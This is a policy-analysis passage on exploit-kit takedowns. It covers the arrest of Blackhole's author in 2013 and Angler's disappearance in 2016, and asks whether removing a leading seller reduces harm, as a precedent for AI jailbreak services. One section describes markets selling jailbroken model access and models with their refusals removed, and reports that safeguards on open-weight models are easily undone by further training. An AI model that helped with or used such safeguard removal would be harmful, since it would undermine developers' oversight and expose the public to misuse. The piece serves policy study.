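# Does removing the leading seller reduce cybercrime? Exploit-kit takedowns as a precedent for AI jailbreak services

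## What were exploit kits, and what does it mean to take one down?

An exploit kit is software that criminals rent to infect computers through their web browsers. When someone visits a web page connected to the kit, it checks their browser for known security flaws and, if it finds one, installs malware the customer has chosen. Exploit kits have existed since at least 2006. By the early 2010s, attack tools of this type reportedly caused about two-thirds of infections among home users, according to Allodi, Kotov and Massacci in *MalwareLab*.

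Blackhole and then its successor, Angler, were the market leaders among exploit kits, meaning the sellers with the largest share of customers or attacks. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in 2013, and Angler disappeared in 2016. Their removal makes it possible to check whether a criminal market does less damage after it loses its biggest supplier.

Exploit kits are one product of crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and support to customers who could not build them. Newcomers can buy the hard parts, which lowers the barrier to entry (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, *Plug and Prey?*). *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) divides this economy into profit centres, which take money from victims through schemes such as bank fraud or fake antivirus software, and support centres, which sell services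 to other criminals. An exploit kit is a support centre, so victims do not pay its author. The damage depends on what customers do with the computers they reach, so taking down the kit can reduce harm only through its effect on those customers.

### How an infection worked

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traced how exploit kits infect computers, using 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had collected. The victim opens a website, often a legitimate one that an intruder has tampered with. Hidden code on the page sends the browser through a series of intermediate pages to a server running the kit. The kit checks the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins (add-ons such as Java or Flash) and picks an attack to match. If one of those programs is out of date and still has the flaw that the attack exploits, the attack makes the computer download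 and run the customer's malware. If everything is up to date, the attack normally fails. Security researchers call this a drive-by download because the victim doesn't have to agree to it.

Three kinds of people shared the work. The kit's author wrote and maintained the attack software. Traffic suppliers brought in visitors by tampering with websites or buying cheap advertising traffic. The malware customer paid for the kit and the traffic and decided what to install, such as a program that stole bank passwords or one used to sell others access to the machine. Some middlemen bundled all these steps and sold infected computers by the thousand.

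The prices give a rough idea of how a kit's customers made money. Grier and colleagues found one service paying $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9–14% of visitors, so a thousand visits yielded about 90 to 140 machines. Thomas and colleagues list infected computers in the United States or Britain at $100–180 per thousand, which would make that batch worth about $9 to $25. Outside those countries and Europe, the rate was under $10 per thousand, so the same batch would have fetched $1.40 at most, which might not cover the cost of the traffic. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different sellers and years, but a customer's margin clearly depended on the kit's success rate.

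### Why renting replaced selling

Buyers of early kits paid once and installed the kit on their own server, much as they would ordinary software. A single-domain licence for a kit called Phoenix cost $400 in late 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's author then introduced rentals of ready-made servers, with hosting, domain registration, updates and support included. Grier and colleagues put the rent at $50 for an hour and $500 for a month, but could not explain why the range was so narrow. Thomas and colleagues give $50 for a day, which seems more likely.

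Rental suited customers because running a kit had become laborious. The domains that hosted kits stayed active for a median of 2.5 hours, while the compromised websites that sent them visitors lasted a median of 44 days, so someone had to keep registering new domains and redirecting the traffic to them. Rental probably suited developers too, since it kept the code on their own servers, where it was harder to copy. When Allodi and colleagues tested ten kits that had leaked from the black market, six performed identically, and the researchers suspected that some were copies or renamed versions of the same product.

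An exploit kit's author also had to keep updating it. Allodi and colleagues tested the ten kits, released between 2007 and 2011, on Windows machines loaded with random but plausible mixes of browsers and plug-ins from different years. An earlier trial had shown that an individual exploit (an attack on one particular flaw) worked either every time or never, so a kit's success rate depended mostly on how many of its visitors ran old software. The kits did well against software from before about 2009 and much worse against anything newer. The Eleonore kit infected about half the machines with software from 2006–2008, but its infection rate fell to its lowest level within the next two years of software releases. Bleeding Life did best against software from 2009–2011 and infected no machines with later software. The researchers tested frozen copies, so their results also indicate that when an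 author stops updating a kit, it becomes less effective over a year or two as users update their software.

To avoid antivirus detection, kit authors kept changing the outer layer of their code while reusing most of what lay underneath. *Kizzle*, by Stock, Livshits and Zorn, describes a detector that exploits this pattern. Blackhole's author normally replaced the kit's malicious Java file once or twice a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013). Kit authors also added exploits for new flaws at a speed that iTnews' *#BlackHat*, a report from a 2012 security conference, called astonishing. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a Russian criminal market, found that newer kits carried fewer exploits than those of 2011, which fits earlier evidence that kit authors were concentrating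 on the reliable ones.

Customers who rented a kit therefore depended on its author. Malwarebytes pointed out that they would lose their updates if he disappeared, whereas customers who hosted their own copy could, with enough skill, keep it going for a while. This dependence is the best reason to expect a takedown to work, but renters could switch to any other working kit, and several authors may be offering one.

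### Kinds of takedown

A takedown is any action meant to stop a criminal service. The main kinds of takedown remove different things, some of which a service can replace far more easily than others.

Arrest removes the person who writes the updates. Thomas and colleagues consider it the most lasting remedy, though they say one arrest can be followed by copycats and competitors. Arrests are also rare, because many leading cybercriminals live in countries where foreign police get little cooperation (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, *How to Disrupt a Market*, 2026) and others stay anonymous.

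Seizing domains or servers removes equipment but leaves the operators free. A kit whose domains lasted only a few hours anyway lost little when one more was seized. Losing servers matters more, but criminals can often buy replacements. After defenders took down MegaD, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control), it returned to its original operation within a month.

In a civil suit, a company asks a court to act against the service, often by transferring the service's domains to the company. The company doesn't have to wait for a criminal prosecution, but the result may be no more durable than any other seizure. Thomas and colleagues describe luxury brands that won control of tens of thousands of domains from shops selling counterfeits. Sales continued almost as before because the suits covered only some of each seller's domains and typically took two months to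 take effect, and the sellers kept spares.

Pressure on upstream suppliers targets the lawful firms that a criminal service depends on, such as hosts and payment companies. In 2008 network operators cut off McColo, a hosting company whose customers controlled some of the largest spam botnets. Spam fell by more than 35%, and the spammers took five months to move elsewhere. Payment was an even tighter bottleneck. In one study, three banks handled the card payments behind 95% of the spam addresses, and finding a new bank is much harder than registering a new domain. Kit authors were less exposed to pressure on banks because their customers were other criminals, who could pay through loosely regulated digital currencies.

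### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A takedown is usually followed by a claim that it worked, which may refer to the leader's activity, the number of sellers still in business, the total number of attacks, or the harm to victims. The leader's activity is the easiest to measure but the least informative. Threatpost's *Blackhole and Cool Exploit Kits Nearly Extinct* reported that, six weeks after the arrest of Blackhole's creator, one researcher estimated that use of the kit had fallen by about 98%. It also reported that a major ransomware gang had already moved from the creator's other kit to a new one.

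An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose 100 customers each launch 10,000 attacks a month. Sixty rent kit A, twenty rent kit B and twenty rent kit C. One attack in ten causes an infection, and each infection costs the victim $100. Police then arrest the author of kit A. Six of his customers keep using the old version, and the other 54 switch in equal numbers to B, C and a new kit, D.

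| Per month | Before the arrest | After the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with kit A | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Attacks with kit B | 200,000 | 380,000 |
| Attacks with kit C | 200,000 | 380,000 |
| Attacks with kit D | 0 | 180,000 |
| All attacks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Infections | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Victims' losses | $10 million | $10 million |

The leading seller's activity has fallen by 90%, but its customers have moved to other kits and the victims are as badly off as before. This move is called displacement, a term that also covers switching to another tool or another type of crime. The market has also undergone fragmentation, which means that several smaller sellers have replaced one dominant seller. The largest kit used to account for 60% of the attacks, and now no kit accounts for more than 38%.

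Complete displacement is an extreme case. If half of the 54 departing customers gave up crime, attacks would fall to 730,000 and losses to $7.3 million, a drop of 27%, which is still far less than 90%. The takedown may not have caused all of that drop. Suppose browser makers were fixing flaws so fast that losses would have fallen to $8 million anyway. The net effect is the difference between total harm after displacement and what total harm would have been without the takedown. In this case, it would be a saving of $0.7 million a month.

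Attacks and harm can part company too, because

harm = attacks × share that succeed × average loss per infection.

If customers move to a worse kit, the success rate drops and harm falls even though the number of attacks stays the same. If they switch from advertising fraud to ransomware, the average loss may rise enough to offset a fall in attacks. Customers who switch from exploit kits to malicious email no longer appear in exploit-kit statistics, but they still harm people.

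Market structure is also a poor guide to the amount of crime. Gallo and colleagues set up small online markets with 392 volunteers as buyers and sellers. In some markets, the experimenters gave each purchase a 20% chance of not arriving. Participants in those markets traded 18% fewer goods than in undisturbed ones, but the largest seller's share was higher, at 59% compared with 41%. The volunteers were playing for points and no seller was removed, so we can't use the result to predict what follows an arrest, but it is a good reason to count sellers and sales separately.

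### The counterpart in AI

A newer trade sells ways to misuse artificial intelligence. Developers give their models guardrails, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or set-up that gets the model to answer them anyway; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for prompts written for that purpose. How hard this is depends heavily on the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found weaknesses in every system it examined, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

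Open-weight models are a separate problem. Anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and then run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

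AI misuse services sell jailbroken access, models altered to remove refusals, or attacks run with AI. Like exploit-kit sellers, they do a difficult step for people who cannot or would rather not do it themselves. In both markets, the question is how much of the customers' crime stops when the leading seller goes, and how much continues through other sellers, other tools or their own efforts. The answer must depend partly on how long the product keeps working without its seller. A jailbreak for a model on the developer's own servers can stop working as soon as the developer fixes the weakness, so buyers may need a steady supply of new ones, as Blackhole's renters needed new exploits. But a customer with an altered open-weight model on his own computer can keep using it indefinitely.

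## What happened after the author of Blackhole was arrested in 2013?

In early October 2013 Russian police arrested the man who wrote Blackhole, and within six weeks hardly anyone was using the kit. It is much less clear what happened to the crimes his customers had been committing with it, partly because Blackhole may have lost its lead months before the arrest.

### Blackhole's position before the arrest

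Blackhole appeared in 2010. Its author, Dmitry Fedotov, known as Paunch, was 27 when police caught him. Group-IB, a Russian security firm that helped with the investigation, said he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2013). These figures are hard to reconcile, because a licence cost $1,500 a year on the price list that Krebs on Security published in January 2013. At that price, 1,000 licence holders would have paid a total of $125,000 a month, and customers who rented by the day or month paid more. The 1,000 may have included everyone who had ever bought the kit, or $50,000 may have been what Paunch kept after paying his partners. If the count included past buyers, far fewer than 1,000 criminals were looking for a new supplier in October 2013.

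Paunch also ran a more expensive kit called Cool, which researchers first noticed in October 2012. It cost up to $10,000 a month, and in early 2013 only two gangs were using it. One of them spread Reveton, ransomware that showed victims a fake police warning and demanded money. A gang like that could afford the rent, since Symantec estimated that one ransomware group was taking close to $400,000 a month. Cool's customers got new exploits before Blackhole's did. Krebs on Security reports that one exploit appeared in Blackhole about a week after a researcher publicised its use in Cool. An associate who called himself J.P. Morgan advertised a budget of $100,000 for buying exploits for the kits and later doubled it.

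Estimates of Blackhole's market share vary widely. M86 Security traced about 95% of the malicious web addresses it identified in the second half of 2011 to Blackhole, according to eWeek's *HP Security Expert*. Grier and colleagues put Blackhole's share at 29% in spring 2012, but almost half of the sites in their data led straight to a malware file, with no kit they could identify. Among the domains that hosted an identifiable kit, Blackhole's share works out at about 55%. *Exploit Kits* (Hopkins and Dehghantanha, 2015) reports a similar reputed share, 50%, at the time of the arrest.

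Data from two companies suggest that Blackhole had fallen well below that level by then. Lemos (2013) reported in *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* that the security firm Sophos attributed only 4% of the infections it saw in August 2013 to Blackhole, and that the top spot in its weekly chart rotated among several other kits. Microsoft measured the percentage of computers running its security software that encountered each threat at least once in a quarter. The software blocked these attacks, so the figures measure attempted infections rather than successful ones.

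| Share of computers meeting the threat in 2013 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole | 0.88% | 0.35% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Hidden page elements redirecting to attack sites | 0.82% | 0.92% | 0.35% | 0.30% |
| Attacks on a Java flaw disclosed in June 2012 | 0.72% | 0.47% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| Attacks on a Java flaw disclosed in early 2013 | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.43% | 0.24% |

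By this measure, Blackhole declined by 81% between the first and third quarters, before Paunch's arrest, and did not decline afterwards. But in F-Secure's chart, Blackhole dominated until the arrest and then faded, and Cisco (2014) called it "hands down" the most widely used kit in its midyear security report. Each company sees only the attacks that reach its own customers and that its software recognises, which may explain much of the disagreement. Still, Blackhole may already have been past its peak when police arrested Paunch, which would limit how much good the arrest could do.

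### Six weeks of collapse

The first outward sign of the arrest was a lack of updates. Threatpost's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Author Arrested in Russia* reported that Kafeine, a French researcher who tracked exploit kits, noticed that Blackhole's Java files had not changed for almost four days. Paunch's team normally replaced them at least daily. An analyst at Dell SecureWorks told Lemos that the update service had shut down on 4 October and that the encryption service, which hid customers' malware from antivirus software, had become unreachable. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, last recorded large numbers of Blackhole attacks on 9 October. Attacks then dropped almost to zero, and the few that remained used exploits a week and a half old.

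Kafeine estimated that use of Blackhole had fallen by 98% after six weeks. He tracked the major gangs that had been using Paunch's kits, so his estimate reflects those gangs' use of Blackhole and doesn't measure how many people they infected by other means. Threatpost reported that a handful of groups still used Blackhole. The main one sent fake LinkedIn emails with links to its attack pages.

Blackhole's customers left within weeks, much faster than its exploits went out of date. The leaked kits that Allodi and colleagues tested took a year or two to lose their effectiveness. Antivirus detection is one likely reason, since security software would soon have recognised the kit without the encryption service and fresh packaging. Fear may have been another. Trend Micro's Jonathan Leopando noted that people on Russian criminal forums were worried about arrest, because anyone who had bought from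 Paunch or his resellers was presumably in a customer database that police now held (SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest*). Silicon UK also described criminals as highly cautious, knowing that police sometimes take over an arrested person's accounts and pose as him.

Kafeine's 98% figure, which is based on active customers, is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's count of detections, which stayed flat between the third and fourth quarters. Microsoft's software may have kept finding Blackhole code on hacked pages that nobody had cleaned up. It may also have been detecting imitations, since many kits were based on Blackhole.

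In April 2016, two and a half years after the arrest, a Moscow court sentenced Fedotov to seven years in a penal colony and convicted six others, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Infosecurity Magazine's *Blackhole's Paunch Sentenced to 7 Years in Russian Penal Colony* gives the group's terms as five and a half to eight years, with one man convicted in his absence. The investigation removed a whole team, more than most arrests do, though J.P. Morgan was still posting on a criminal forum after news of Fedotov's arrest came out.

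### Where the customers went

Within about two weeks, one group that sent spam through a botnet called Cutwail had switched to another kit, Magnitude. According to SecurityWeek, the group's emails led to a page telling visitors that their browser was out of date. The update it offered was malware called Gameover Zeus. Meanwhile, Magnitude attacked the browser in the background and tried to install a second malicious program. People who fell for the fake update infected themselves whether or not the kit worked, so the group could have kept infecting people without a kit.

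Some spammers did go without exploit kits. Andrew Brandt of the security firm Blue Coat saw the use of kits in spam tail off after about 10 October, while emails that delivered malware in a zip file, by link or attachment, gradually increased. He was cautious about the cause, because spammers had been moving in and out of exploit kits for some time and had used them more in August and early September. Kits also remained common on hacked websites. Cisco found that worldwide spam volume declined overall in 2013 but had been rising since October of that year. The timing fits a move from kits to email, but most spam has nothing to do with malware, and in some countries the volume fell sharply.

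It is unclear which kits gained the most. A Sophos adviser said that Glazunov and Neutrino were the most common kits after the arrest, but could not tell which kit had picked up most of Blackhole's business. Cisco Talos saw no change in Neutrino, Styx or Nuclear activity in October 2013, and hardly any Fiesta activity. In 2014, however, Cisco reported on its blog that Fiesta and Neutrino were among the kits that had become more active since the arrest. It also published a count of 593 attacks since January 2014, of which 24 used Fiesta and two used Neutrino.

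Sweet Orange shows how misleading these counts can be. Cisco Talos recorded a 214% increase shortly after the arrest, then reported that the kit had disappeared by about 17 October. Yet Sweet Orange, Magnitude and Angler were the three kits that Trend Micro's systems encountered most often in 2014, according to a post reproduced in herrymorison's *What's New in Exploit Kits in 2014*. A Cisco researcher later explained that Sweet Orange changed the pattern of its web addresses every day, making it very hard to track. The kit may therefore have gone undetected in October 2013 rather than disappeared.

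By November 2013 the Reveton gang, Cool's main customer, had moved to a private kit, which its developers did not offer on the open market. Kafeine and his colleagues named it Angler. J.P. Morgan had returned to the forum in October with a budget of $450,000. Krebs on Security quotes his announcement that, "in light of recent events", he wanted to build a new exploit kit and reserve the exploits he bought for his own side. Neither Krebs nor Kafeine connected this project to Angler. The arrest removed the best-known developer but left a buyer with money for exploits and a gang that could pay for a kit built with them.

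Over the following year several kits competed for the rest of the market. Hopkins and Dehghantanha found that only a minority of the kits seen in 2013 lasted into 2014, when four newcomers (Angler, Flashpack, Magnitude and RIG) held about two-thirds of the market. RIG first appeared on criminal forums in April 2014, although Angler and Magnitude were already in use by November 2013, and Magnitude was an existing kit under a new name. Espinoza (2014) reported in *Tracking Moving Targets* that Recorded Future, an intelligence company, searched 600,000 web sources for the most discussed kits of late 2014 and found RIG, Sweet Orange and Angler at the top. That ranking measures publicity, which is only loosely related to attacks, but it also fits a market with several sizeable sellers.

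### What fell by 87%?

The best-known statistic about the arrest comes from Cisco's midyear report and press release, which state that the number of exploit kits had dropped by 87% since police caught Paunch. Read literally, this means that most sellers had gone out of business. Cisco's blog post makes a slightly different claim, that the number of "active" kits had fallen by 87% and that more competition had not led to more "deployed" kits.

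The 87% fall does not make sense as a fall in the number of kits. The same report lists 17 named kits that Cisco had seen since January 2014. If those were the remaining 13%, there would have been about 130 before the arrest, yet Grier and colleagues had needed only ten groupings to cover 92% of the malicious addresses in their 2012 data. Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits*, an overview from early 2015, describes a significant dip in the number of kits in 2014 but still counts 70 in circulation. Cisco's chart of the decline doesn't help much, because it doesn't explain what its percentages are of and covers only January to April 2014, which leaves out the months just before and after the arrest.

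CIO New Zealand's *Cisco Blackhole arrest cuts exploit kit traffic* (2014) gives the clearest account of what Cisco measured. Cisco's researchers examined requests for web addresses and checked whether each came from a known exploit kit. Requests from known kits fell by 87%. The figure therefore describes recognised traffic from kits in use and should not be quoted as a count of sellers. The period is somewhat uncertain, because the article places the fall in the first half of 2014 while Cisco's own documents measure it from the arrest.

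The figure probably exaggerates the decline even as a measure of traffic. Levi Gunder, a technical team leader at Cisco, warned that fewer identifications might not mean less malware, because some kits, such as Sweet Orange, were harder to recognise than others. Suppose that Cisco's systems recognised 90% of Blackhole's traffic but only 30% of its rivals' traffic (both numbers are invented). If every Blackhole customer moved to a rival after the arrest and kept attacking at the same rate, their measured traffic would fall by two-thirds. Cisco's researchers later noted that customers seemed to be choosing kits for their ability to evade detection, which would produce this kind of error.

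Computerworld New Zealand's *Web-based exploits decline, users still slow to patch* (2015) reports another steep drop from Cisco's next annual report, with unique hits from exploit kits falling by 88% between May and November 2014. If both of Cisco's figures measured the same thing, kit traffic would have ended that year at under 2% of its level before the arrest. That seems too little business to support the fierce competition Trend Micro described, so either the two measures differ or Cisco was missing much of the traffic. The later drop also began seven months after the arrest, which makes Paunch's absence a less obvious explanation for it.

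Cisco's claim that no clear leader had emerged is better supported, because Trend Micro reached the same conclusion from its own traffic. Cool comes first in Cisco's count, with 160 of the 593 attacks, ahead of a kit called Goon with 132 and Angler with 81. This is odd, because Cool was supposed to have nearly vanished by then. The Reveton gang had been using its own version of Cool shortly before researchers gave Angler a separate name, so Cisco's systems may have labelled some of the gang's Angler attacks as Cool. If all 160 belonged to Angler, Angler would already have had 41% of the total, and the market would have been less open than it appeared.

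### How well did the experts predict it?

Most experts whom journalists interviewed in October 2013 expected the arrest to have little lasting effect. Fraser Howard of Sophos said that other kits already dominated the market and that Blackhole's customers could simply move to them. Richard Henderson of FortiGuard Labs was sure that rivals would fill the gap but would not say when. Grier and colleagues had written in 2012 that many other kits could replace any one that disappeared. They were right about the supply of kits, since customers had alternatives from the first week. In 2014, Sophos commented that the arrest had done little to stop new and better kits from emerging.

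F-Secure asked whether the kits would level out or one would take over. No seller dominated in 2014, but Gunder predicted that August that another kit would eventually dominate as Blackhole had. By 2015, Angler accounted for more than 82% of the attacks and infections in the data that Hopkins and Dehghantanha cite. The gap between dominant kits therefore lasted between one and two years, or longer if Sophos was right that Blackhole had already lost its lead by the summer of 2013.

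Jeff Williams of Dell SecureWorks was more hopeful. He correctly predicted that existing copies of Blackhole would fail or become irrelevant without its update and encryption services. He also argued that police would achieve more by going after kits than botnets because there were fewer kits. He thought the arrest would deter some criminals. Deterrence is difficult to observe, but the private kit and the increased exploit budget suggest that at least some of the people closest to Paunch became more secretive in response.

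Curt Wilson of Arbor Networks said Blackhole might return if its code had leaked. The code had leaked, and in 2015 Malwarebytes found someone using it. According to The Register's *Blackhole's back*, the attacks came from hacked websites and reused Blackhole's structure and its old Java and PDF exploits. Only the malware they installed was new, and few antivirus products recognised it. The attacker was also working on new attack pages. The Register expected a low infection rate because the exploits were so dated, and questioned why anyone would use them when up-to-date kits were easy to get. The code may have appealed because it was free. Blackhole was still being used after the arrest, but it was no longer much of a threat without someone to supply new exploits.

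### What can be said about total harm?

How much the arrest could have reduced crime depends first on how much crime still relied on Blackhole. If Sophos's 4% is right, the infections Sophos saw would have fallen by only 4% even if every Blackhole customer had given up crime that day. If Blackhole really had half the market, the arrest could have prevented at most about half of all exploit-kit infections. Including Cool raises either estimate, particularly because its customers were large ransomware gangs, but the biggest gang had a new kit within weeks.

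The most prominent series of infection data cannot show whether the arrest reduced infections. Microsoft's removal tool cleaned 5.6 of every 1,000 computers in the third quarter of 2013 and 17.8 in the fourth, just after the arrest. The rate rose because Microsoft had updated the tool to detect two common deceptive programs (Lemos, 2014, *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception*). That increase would have hidden any smaller rise or fall in infections.

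Microsoft's figures for attempted attacks are more helpful. Attacks on the two Java flaws in the table above each fell by more than 40% between the third and fourth quarters, which would fit a real disruption after the arrest. *SIRv16*, a blog post about the same data, says some of the decline in exploits correlated with the arrest, and some might have come from kit authors switching exploits. A third Java attack became more common in the same quarter. The largest fall in redirects to attack sites, from 0.92% to 0.35%, came before the arrest.

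By 2014 too much else had changed to isolate the effect of one arrest. Java had been behind 98% of the compromises that Cisco Talos saw in October 2013. Newer versions of Java updated automatically and needed the user's permission to run unsigned code, and some browsers began to block old versions, so exploit kits would have declined even if Paunch had not been arrested. In June 2014 the US Justice Department announced an operation against Gameover Zeus, which was also a major channel for the CryptoLocker ransomware. Newer ransomware called CryptoWall soon replaced CryptoLocker, and criminals were spreading it with RIG, one of the kits competing for Blackhole's former customers.

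Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this period. *The Decline of Exploit Kits*, a student thesis, credits arrests of leading authors with stopping the growth of exploit kits, but its data are blog posts and tweets from 2016 and 2017, long after Blackhole, when Angler had gone too. Hopkins and Dehghantanha argue that kits were not declining. They dispute the judgement of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which ranked kits fourth among threats in December 2013 and eighth, with a decreasing trend, in January 2015. But they rely largely on market shares, such as Angler's 82%, which don't show whether the whole market was growing or shrinking.

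Money lost is the most important outcome, but it has the least evidence. Most of Paunch's customers used Blackhole to spread programs that stole from online bank accounts, and Krebs thought the kit had probably contributed to thefts of tens of millions of dollars from small and medium-sized businesses. The Russian court dealt with only 25 million roubles of damage, or roughly $0.8 million at the 2013 exchange rate. There is no comparable figure for the year after the arrest. The evidence supports a short disruption, and probably a reduction in exploit-kit attacks that lasted into 2014, though smaller than 87%. It doesn't show whether victims lost less money, because customers may have kept stealing through email or through kits that Cisco couldn't recognise.

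## Why did Angler vanish in 2016, and did attacks fall with it?

Angler, the kit that the Reveton gang adopted after Blackhole's collapse, disappeared even faster than Blackhole had. Kafeine's tracker recorded its last attack on the morning of 7 June 2016. Within two weeks the security firm Proofpoint reported that traffic from all exploit kits had fallen by 96% since the start of April. Russian police had just arrested a gang with links to Angler, but the arrests may not fully explain the kit's disappearance. Investigators disagree about who ran Angler, and Proofpoint reported that its traffic was falling before the arrests.

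### Angler at its height

Angler had most of the market by 2015. Trend Micro attributed 59.5% of that year's exploit-kit activity to it (TrendLabs, *After Angler*, 2016), and SecurityWeek's *Exploit Kit Activity Down 96% Since April* (2016) puts its share at about two-thirds in the first three months of 2016. The Register's *Demise of Angler, the world's worst exploit kit, still shrouded in mystery* gives a lower share, 40% of all exploit-kit infections, but this may be a misreading of the kit's success rate. Menn (2015), in *Cisco security researchers disable big distributor of 'ransomware'*, reported that Angler infected up to 40% of the computers it targeted, which would be roughly three or four times the rate shown on Blackhole's control panels.

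Cisco Talos estimated that Angler generated more than $60 million a year in ransoms (Biasini, 2015, *Threat Spotlight*). Victims' browsers connected to rented proxy servers, which hid the server that held the exploits. Another machine checked that the proxies were working and collected their logs. Talos studied one of these monitoring machines, which tracked 147 proxies over a month, and estimated that the operation behind it was taking about $3 million a month in ransoms. That operation accounted for about half of the Angler activity Talos could see, so Talos doubled the operation's annual income to estimate the total. The doubling assumes that the other half of Angler's traffic was just as profitable.

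These sums are what victims paid to Angler's users, so they measure harm rather than Angler's rental income, which is unknown. The $34 million that British police later called Angler's annual turnover seems to be the same kind of estimate, since Fratello gives that figure as a year's gross ransom revenue.

In October 2015 Cisco tried to disrupt Angler's hosting. More than a third of the internet addresses that served Angler in July had belonged to one company, Limestone Networks in Dallas, where the criminals paid for servers with stolen credit cards. One account bought 815 servers in a week. Limestone cut the criminals off, and Cisco updated its own products to block Angler's proxies and published detection rules for everyone else. About half of the computers that Angler infected had been connecting to Limestone's servers, but Angler still dominated the market the following winter, evidently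 because its operators found other hosts.

### The collapse, week by week

| 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Angler goes quiet for several weeks, then returns |
| Late April | Nuclear, another leading kit, disappears |
| 11 May | A rival kit, Neutrino, starts delivering CryptXXX, ransomware previously seen only with Angler |
| Mid-May | Angler's traffic drops sharply in Proofpoint's data |
| About 1 June | Necurs, a botnet that sends malicious email, goes offline |
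| Early June | News breaks that Russian police have arrested 50 people over the Lurk bank thefts |
| 7 June | Last recorded Angler attack |
| 9 June | Neutrino doubles its monthly price |
| Late June | Necurs returns |

Nuclear, a kit dating from about 2009, disappeared before Angler did, and no arrest explains its exit. The security firm Check Point published an analysis of Nuclear's infrastructure in April 2016 and reported in May that its operators earned about $100,000 a month under a leader in Krasnodar, Russia. Kafeine told SecurityWeek that the research might have scared the operators. A forum administrator announced that Nuclear had retired.

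The exact date of Nuclear's disappearance is uncertain. One researcher last saw a Nuclear campaign in mid-April, Kafeine and Symantec put the end around the start of May, and a Proofpoint graph shows some activity later in May. SecurityWeek says that Angler largely replaced Nuclear, so Angler should have been gaining customers that spring.

### Who ran Angler?

Lurk was a gang that stole from Russian companies and banks using malware of the same name. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security firm, helped police investigate the gang and announced the arrests in *The Hackers Who Stole 45 Million Dollars*, which does not mention Angler. The firm publicly linked Lurk to Angler almost three months later. According to Kaspersky Lab's *The Hunt for Lurk* (2016), the gang had up to 40 regular members and spent tens of thousands of dollars a month on its network. When banks improved their security and thefts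 brought in less, the gang began renting out Angler, which it had built to spread its own malware.

Kaspersky Lab's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) says this conclusion came from analysing Lurk's infrastructure, but neither account sets out the technical evidence. The dates also do not quite fit, since Angler became available for hire in late 2013, while *The Hunt for Lurk* places the gang's lean period in 2014.

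Biasini, of Cisco Talos, examined over 125 domains that controlled Lurk's malware and found that a single account had registered about 85% of them. The same account owned a domain that supplied malware to an Angler server and others that redirected victims to the kit. This is good evidence of a connection, but the operators of Lurk and Angler could have bought domains from the same middleman. Biasini also traced some of Necurs's control domains to the account. Necurs went down around the time of the arrests but was back within about three weeks, which would be surprising if police had caught the people who ran everything registered to that account. Biasini acknowledged that he could not be certain the operations were connected.

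In February 2022 a court in Yekaterinburg sentenced 21 members of Lurk to between five and 14 years in prison. RFE/RL's report on the verdict, *Russian Hackers Allegedly Tied To FSB And Hack Of U.S. Democratic Party*, covers the theft of about $15.6 million from Russian financial institutions but does not mention Angler.

British and American investigators attribute Angler to someone else. In 2019 a British court jailed Zain Qaiser, who had bought advertising traffic for the Reveton gang, and the National Crime Agency (NCA) said that his group "owned and operated" Angler. *Suspected head of prolific cybercrime groups arrested and extradited* (Jacques, 2024) reported that the agency had identified the group's leader as Maksim Silnikau, a Belarusian it believes used the name J.P. Morgan. An associate of Paunch used the same name when he bought exploits for him and announced a new kit just after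 Paunch's arrest. Another of Silnikau's alleged aliases was "xxx", and Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, noted that the kit was named "XXX" in Angler's control panel.

The American charges fit this account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of International Malvertising and Ransomware Schemes Extradited from Poland* dates the start of an alleged scheme to spread Angler and other malware to October 2013, the month news of Paunch's arrest emerged. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. A judge in Virginia sentenced Silnikau to 16 years in August 2026 for a later ransomware business, but the Angler case in New Jersey was still open, according to *Ransom Cartel Leader Sentenced to 16 Years in U.S* (Paganini, 2026).

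Both accounts could be partly right. Lurk may have written the kit or run its servers while J.P. Morgan's group paid for exploits and brought in traffic. Lurk's involvement would explain why Angler stopped within about a week of the arrests, though Sophos cautioned then that the timing did not prove the arrests were the cause. Europol denied arresting Angler's operators, and the Russian authorities did not answer The Register's questions about the kit.

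Spanish police did not arrest Silnikau until July 2023. If he ran Angler, its leader stayed free for seven years after it vanished, and he must have abandoned the kit because he had lost people he relied on or feared being arrested next. The earlier arrests probably helped to end Angler, but the evidence that they caught its owner is weak. The case is much less clear than Blackhole's in this respect.

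### What customers did

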